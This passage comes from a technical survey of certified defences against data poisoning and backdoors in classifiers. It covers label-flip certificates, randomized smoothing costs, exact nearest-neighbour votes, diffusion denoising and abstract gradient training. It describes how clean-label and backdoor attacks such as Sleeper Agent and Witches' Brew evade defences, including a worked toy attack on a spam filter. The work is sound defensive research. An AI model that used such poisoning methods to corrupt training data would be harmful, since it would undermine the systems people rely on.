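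Weber and colleagues aimed to stop attackers who use a specific pattern to cause a targeted error, so that an attacker would gain nothing from knowing which pattern is in the training data. They state that the system "can still be vulnerable to other types of poisoning attacks", such as label flipping. They expect that covering both attacks in one framework would require substantial extensions of their method and of Rosenfeld and colleagues'.

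Elsewhere they describe the result more loosely, as the prediction of a model trained on benign data or on "the clean training set". This is accurate for a clean-label backdoor, where removing the patterns restores the original data. For a backdoor with false labels, it is accurate only if those labels alone wouldn't change the prediction. A hundred false labels among 13,007 might not change it, but RAB's digit models were fine-tuned on only 60 images, so each false label has much more influence.

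To certify against changes to both labels and inputs, the defender needs one set of votes from a procedure that protects both, such as bagging or noisy subsets. Adding a separate label-flip certificate isn't enough, because it would apply to a different smoothed classifier.

### Do label certificates cover clean-label attacks?

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their label-flip certificate is also the first certified defence against clean-label attacks. They argue that altering an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label.

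The paper gives no proof of this equivalence, and it appears to fail in general. The weights on the labels, w = Z(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹z, depend on the features Z of all the training messages. Changing one label changes one term in the filter's score, but changing one message's features changes Z and potentially every weight. The certificate holds Z fixed, and Rose and Oprea likewise set the allowed change to training inputs to zero when they describe this scheme.

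Return to the example with 31 training labels, all equal to 1. Let the single feature be the number of times the word "invoice" occurs, which is once in every training message and once in the test message. Without a penalty, the score is

(z₁y₁ + … + z₃₁y₃₁) / (z₁² + … + z₃₁²) = 31/31 = 1,

where zᵢ is the word count of message i and yᵢ is its label. The filter answers 1. The published smoothing algorithm certifies this answer against 3 flips at q = 0.2, and the exact radius is 15.

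An attacker now makes a clean-label change, rewriting one training message so that "invoice" occurs ten times but keeping its correct label. The score falls to (30 + 10)/(30 + 100), or about 0.31, and the filter answers 0, which 15 label flips could not make it do.

The certificate on the altered data is even more misleading. Flipping labels from 1 to 0 can only lower the score, so every noisy copy gives class 0. A provider with the altered set would therefore get an unlimited radius for class 0, although the clean set gives class 1.

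This example is extreme because the regression has no constant term. With a constant term, the fitted score would stay at 1 as long as every label was 1. But in a larger regression with both classes present, a message with unusual features can still strongly influence the fit.

The equivalence does hold when the attacker only exchanges inputs. If the attacker swaps the texts of two messages with different labels, the result is the original set of texts with two labels flipped. The least-squares solution doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so a radius of two covers the swap. An ordinary clean-label attack creates new inputs. Adding fish features to a photograph labelled "dog" produces a mislabelled fish, but it also adds a fish-like input to the training set and removes a dog-like one.

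The defender could turn the remark into a proof for such attacks by showing that each permitted input change moves the vote no more than a known number of label flips would. This would require a bound on how far the weights can move. Otherwise, the defender can follow Rosenfeld and colleagues' general advice and randomize the inputs.

### A stable prediction may be wrong

If the classifier refuses a loan applicant, a pointwise certificate guarantees only that a limited amount of poisoning didn't cause the refusal. The model might have made the same mistake on clean data.

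Researchers can leave wrong predictions out of certified accuracy because they know the correct answers. The mail provider doesn't know the correct class of a new message and sees only the prediction and its radius. A large radius is therefore no reason to trust the filter on a kind of message it usually gets wrong.

### One attack and many test inputs

If 80 of 100 test messages have a radius of at least 20 flips, no attack with 20 flips can change any of those 80 predictions. The pointwise certificates all hold at once because each covers every possible set of 20 flips. They don't limit how many of the other 20 predictions the same attack could change.

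Suppose a filter classifies ten messages, each by the majority of its own five training labels, and the five labels for each message agree. An attacker must flip three labels to change any one prediction, so the pointwise certificates cover all ten predictions at two flips and none at three. But three flips can change only one prediction, because no two messages share a label. A collective certificate would guarantee that at least nine of the ten predictions stay the same after three flips, without specifying which ones.

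Sampling error is a separate problem when a defender certifies many test inputs, because the defender usually reuses the same N models for all of them. If those models are unrepresentative, several certificates can be wrong at once. Dividing the failure probability among the test inputs, as Wang and colleagues suggest, makes it likely that all the certificates are valid together, but it doesn't turn them into a collective certificate.

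## What does repeated training cost, and when can it be avoided?

A mail provider that certifies predictions by voting has to train N filters instead of one, store them all, and run every incoming message through each. Storing 1,000 networks of 11 million parameters each takes about 44 gigabytes. If the provider adds new training messages, it has to train all N filters again, because the old votes were based on the old training set.

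### How much training the votes need

The cost depends on how much data each model sees. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, trained 10,000 models on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Most other experiments used far smaller training sets:

| Experiment | Models | Training images per model | Images in one pass over all models |
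|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Jia and colleagues, MNIST | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Rose and Oprea, MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Hong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000,000 |

Weber and colleagues' 1,000 CIFAR-10 models together process only as many images in one pass over their training data as a single model trained on the full data set. Partition ensembles have the same advantage however many parts they use, because each example goes to only one model.

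Hong and colleagues limited the training time with a procedure that takes 15 seconds per model on one A100 graphics processor, or 1.7 days for all 10,000 models. The runs don't depend on each other, so 40 processors could finish in about an hour, although the total computation would be the same. Parallel training therefore helps most when a single model trains quickly. If one model took a day to train, 1,000 votes would take nearly three years of processor time.

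These runs used the most training data of the image experiments. The largest networks were ResNet-18s, with about 11 million parameters. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned one on 1% of ImageNette, and Saxena and colleagues trained one with DP-SGD on all of CIFAR-10. Both started from pretrained weights.

### One set of models for many messages

The provider can reuse its N models for every message and divide the failure probability of 0.001 among the messages, as Jia and colleagues did with their test images.

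The number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of messages. If 1,000 unanimous models give a certain radius for one message, about 2,330 give the same radius for 10,000 messages, and 3,000 for a million. But the provider has to choose the number of messages in advance, and must train new models after reaching that number.

### The limit that sampling sets

Even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify a large radius. The following table gives the number of label flips that a unanimous vote certifies for one message, using the Clopper-Pearson bound on the vote share with two classes and a failure probability of 0.001.

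| Unanimous models | q = 0.3, KL formula | q = 0.3, tight bound | q = 0.475, KL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 9 | 359 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 14 | 588 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 21 | 818 |

At q = 0.3, each additional flip roughly doubles the number of models that the KL formula requires. If 10 of 1,000 models disagree, the formula certifies three flips instead of five.

Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 74.7% of the handwritten 1s and 7s against 500 flips at this noise level. With the KL formula, certifying against 500 flips requires the losing class's vote share to be about 10⁻¹⁴⁸ or less. The tight bound raises that limit to about 10⁻⁷⁵, but confirming a share that small by sampling would still take around 10⁷⁶ models, even if they all voted the same way. Only an analytic bound, such as their Chernoff bound for linear regression, can certify radii this large.

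The much better figures for q = 0.475 depend on a unanimous vote, even though nearly half the labels in every copy are wrong. With 31 identical training labels, the majority learner gives the right class only 61% of the vote at this noise level. If 610 of 1,000 models vote for that class, the KL formula certifies robustness to only one label flip.

A learner that averages over thousands of labels can still produce a nearly unanimous vote. At q = 0.475, the regression of Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 63.8% of the digits against 2,000 flips. Even with the tight bound, this requires the losing digit's share of the vote to be below about 0.0004%. Part of this agreement may come from a bias towards one digit. The votes would probably be much less consistent for a neural network that fits its wrong labels closely.

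The analytic method is also fast. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that on most of their data sets, certifying an input took about as long as classifying it with a neural network. However, it requires the prediction to be a linear function of the labels.

### Exact votes for nearest neighbours

Weber and colleagues found that the defender can also calculate the vote share exactly for a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the most common label among the K training examples closest to the test input. This classifier has no training step, so noise on the training inputs affects the prediction only by changing their distances from the test input.

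Gaussian noise gives these distances a known distribution. If xᵢ is a training input with d numbers, its squared distance from x after the noise, divided by σ², has a noncentral chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The distribution's other parameter, the noncentrality, is ‖xᵢ − x‖²/σ². The classifier sorts the distances into L levels and breaks ties by the order of the examples in the training set. The algorithm then works as follows:

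1. For every training example and every level, calculate the probability that the noisy distance falls in that level.
2. Pick one example as the K-th nearest and fix its level. For each class, calculate how likely it is that 0, 1, 2 or more of its examples are closer, adding one example at a time. If two legitimate messages are closer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, then neither is closer with probability 0.4, exactly one with 0.5, and both with 0.1.
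3. Multiply the results for the different classes to get the probability of each possible tally, such as two spam messages and one legitimate one. Multiplying is valid because the noise is independent across examples.
4. Add up the probabilities over all choices of the K-th nearest example and its level. The vote share of "spam" is the total probability of the tallies that spam wins.

The result is the exact p, so the certificate has no failure probability and is not limited by the number of votes. It applies to the version of the classifier that uses distance levels.

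With C classes, Weber and colleagues prove that the running time grows at most as K^(2+C) n² L C. The factor K^C grows quickly with the number of classes, but it greatly overstates the number of tallies. With K = 3 and ten classes, it is 59,049, but only 220 tallies add up to three neighbours. The factor n² also seems avoidable. Step 2 can fill a table for all examples in one pass, and if the program stores it, the running time should grow in proportion to n. Weber and colleagues mention a linear-time algorithm only for K = 1.

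The method was tested on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 numbers each, using 1% of the emails (46) for training. With K = 3, L = 200 and σ = 0.5, ordinary accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 98.7% without noise. The table covers emails that fooled the undefended classifier when a trigger of length 0.1 was added.

| Trigger | RAB correct | RAB certified | Best removal method correct |
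|---|---|---|---|
| One number changed | 54.6% | 36.4% | 9.6% |
| Four numbers changed | 50.0% | 33.3% | 9.6% |
| All numbers changed | 58.3% | 41.7% | 8.1% |

RAB's results may come from only about a dozen emails per trigger, because its percentages match fractions with denominators of 11 or 12, apart from a small rounding difference. The percentages for the removal methods don't fit such small denominators, so the two sets of results may not cover the same emails. The comparison also puts the removal methods at a disadvantage. They normally examine a network's internal features, but a nearest-neighbour classifier has none, so Weber and colleagues gave them its output predictions instead.

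The classifier was too simple for images. Its ordinary accuracy with noise was 77.3% on MNIST and 18.8% on CIFAR-10, and it certified less than 2% of the triggered images that had fooled the undefended version.

Certifying one image took 2.5 seconds, two to three times faster than RAB with neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. But those tests used only 50 to 60 training images, and the provider has to repeat the calculation for every message. With 13,007 training messages, certifying each message would take about 9 to 11 minutes if the time grows linearly with the size of the training set, or more than 30 hours if it grows quadratically.

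The speed comparison is between two different kinds of learner. Nearest neighbours need no training, so drawing noise and counting votes would take fairly little compute for them too. The exact method's main benefit is that it can use vote shares too close to 1 to establish by sampling.

Rose and Oprea also cite certificates designed for decision trees, and for nearest neighbours whose training labels an attacker has flipped.

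### Removing the noise before training

Hong and colleagues address another cost of RAB, which is that its models learn from noisy images. They remove most of the noise before training with a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover images from noisy versions. For each vote, the defender does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image.
2. Run each noisy image once through an existing diffusion model, at the setting that matches σ.
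3. Train a classifier on the cleaned images, and classify the test image.

The noise covers up the attacker's small changes, and the denoising makes the images look natural again. Denoising and training happen after the noise is added, so they count as part of the base learner. The radius is still σ Φ⁻¹(p), but p now also depends on the denoiser. The certificate doesn't cover tampering with the diffusion model or its training data.

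Hong and colleagues' method still requires an ensemble, and they recommend over 1,000 rounds of noising, denoising and training. Training one model is only enough to prove that p is at least 0.001, and proving that p exceeds one half takes at least ten models that all agree.

The certificates are small compared with the attacks in the same paper. Even if all 10,000 CIFAR-10 models had used the same noise level and agreed, the radius would be at most 3.20σ, which is 3.20 at the strongest noise level (σ = 1). The attacks could change up to 500 images, each by a length of at least 3.5. One change of that size exceeds the radius, and 500 such changes have a combined length of 78.

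Bagging already covered changes of any size to correctly labelled images, although Hong and colleagues say they are the first to certify non-trivial robustness to clean-label attacks. Without an attack, their models' accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise.

The paper's other experiments tested how well denoising works when the defender doesn't train a large ensemble. They come with no certificate. The table shows results for three attacks by an attacker who knows the victim's network:

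| Attack | Success, no denoising | Success, σ = 0.1 | Success, σ = 0.25 | Accuracy, no denoising | Accuracy, σ = 0.1 | Accuracy, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 4% | 0% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 71% | 54% | 10% | 92.2% | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 40.5% | 66.5% | 19.5% | 92.4% | 84.4% | 71.8% |

Bullseye Polytope poisons the fine-tuning of a pretrained network, and denoising stopped it almost completely with little loss of accuracy. The other two attacks poison training from random weights, where denoising at σ = 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Weak denoising made Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, more successful.

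None of these attackers planned for the denoising. Mehra and colleagues found that noise in training stopped protecting the model once the attacker took it into account, so a stronger attack might do better here too. Hong and colleagues point out that the attacks failed even at sizes where they could certify nothing, so either current attacks are weak or the certificate is loose.

Hong and colleagues also suggest a way to recover accuracy, but it breaks the certificate. The defender first trains for several passes on the original, possibly poisoned images and then continues on the denoised ones. They claim that the guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on how the model is trained. But it does require the poisoned data to reach the model only after noise is added, and the first passes use the images without noise. Starting from a network trained on trusted outside data avoids this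 problem.

### Bounding a single training run

A defender can also certify an ordinary model without any votes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value it could reach under the permitted changes to the training data. If every combination of parameter values within these ranges gives a message the same class, no permitted attack can change the prediction for that message.

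The calculation follows one training run. At the start, each parameter's range is a single number, because the attacker can't change the initial values. At every step, the defender works out the smallest and largest gradient that each training example could produce, given the current ranges. The defender then combines these into bounds on the average gradient and updates the ranges.

How the gradients combine depends on the attack. If the attacker can replace examples with anything, the replacements' gradients can be arbitrarily large, so the training procedure clips each gradient entry to between −κ and κ. Suppose the filter has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each of the 100 examples in a batch has a gradient of 0.2. With κ = 1, replacing one example can move the average gradient to any value from (99 × 0.2 − 1)/100 = 0.188 to (99 × 0.2 + 1)/100 = 0.208. With a learning rate of 0.1,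 the parameter after this step lies between −0.0208 and −0.0188. The calculation for the next step has to cover every value in this range.

If the attacker can change examples only slightly, the defender can bound the gradients of the changed examples without clipping. Sosnin and colleagues also cover the removal of examples.

This approach avoids several drawbacks of voting. The basic operations on ranges take at most four times as long as the same operations on single numbers, so a certified run should take only a few times as long as an ordinary one. The same ranges work for all test messages. The certificates have no failure probability, and they hold even if the attacker knows the initial parameters and the order of the examples, whereas a voting defender has to keep the noise draws secret. But each run assumes a particular limit on the attack, so finding the certified radius may take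 several runs.

The certificate applies only to training with the same initial parameters, data order and settings. If the defender trains again with a different random seed, the new model needs its own calculation.

The main difficulty is that the ranges can become too wide to certify anything. Suppose a parameter θ has the gradient θ − y, where y is a fixed number. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary training step shrinks the distance between two values of θ by 10%. But arithmetic on ranges treats θ and its gradient as if they could vary independently, so it widens the range by 10%. After 100 steps without clipping, the true difference is about 0.003% of its original size, while the calculated range is about 13,800 times its original width.

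Two further simplifications widen the ranges. The calculation lets the attacker alter different examples for each parameter, although a real attack has to alter the same examples for all of them. It also allows n altered examples in every batch, although the certificate covers only n in the whole data set.

Sosnin and colleagues describe more precise alternatives. Polytopes, regions with flat sides, can represent how the parameters depend on one another, but the defender has to solve a set of optimization problems at every step. Mixed-integer programs can give even tighter bounds, but solving them is NP-hard, so the time may grow exponentially with problem size.

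The method could also strengthen a voting defence, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two. The parameter ranges could show how many altered examples each model in a partition ensemble withstands. EnsembleCert uses this kind of information for label flips.
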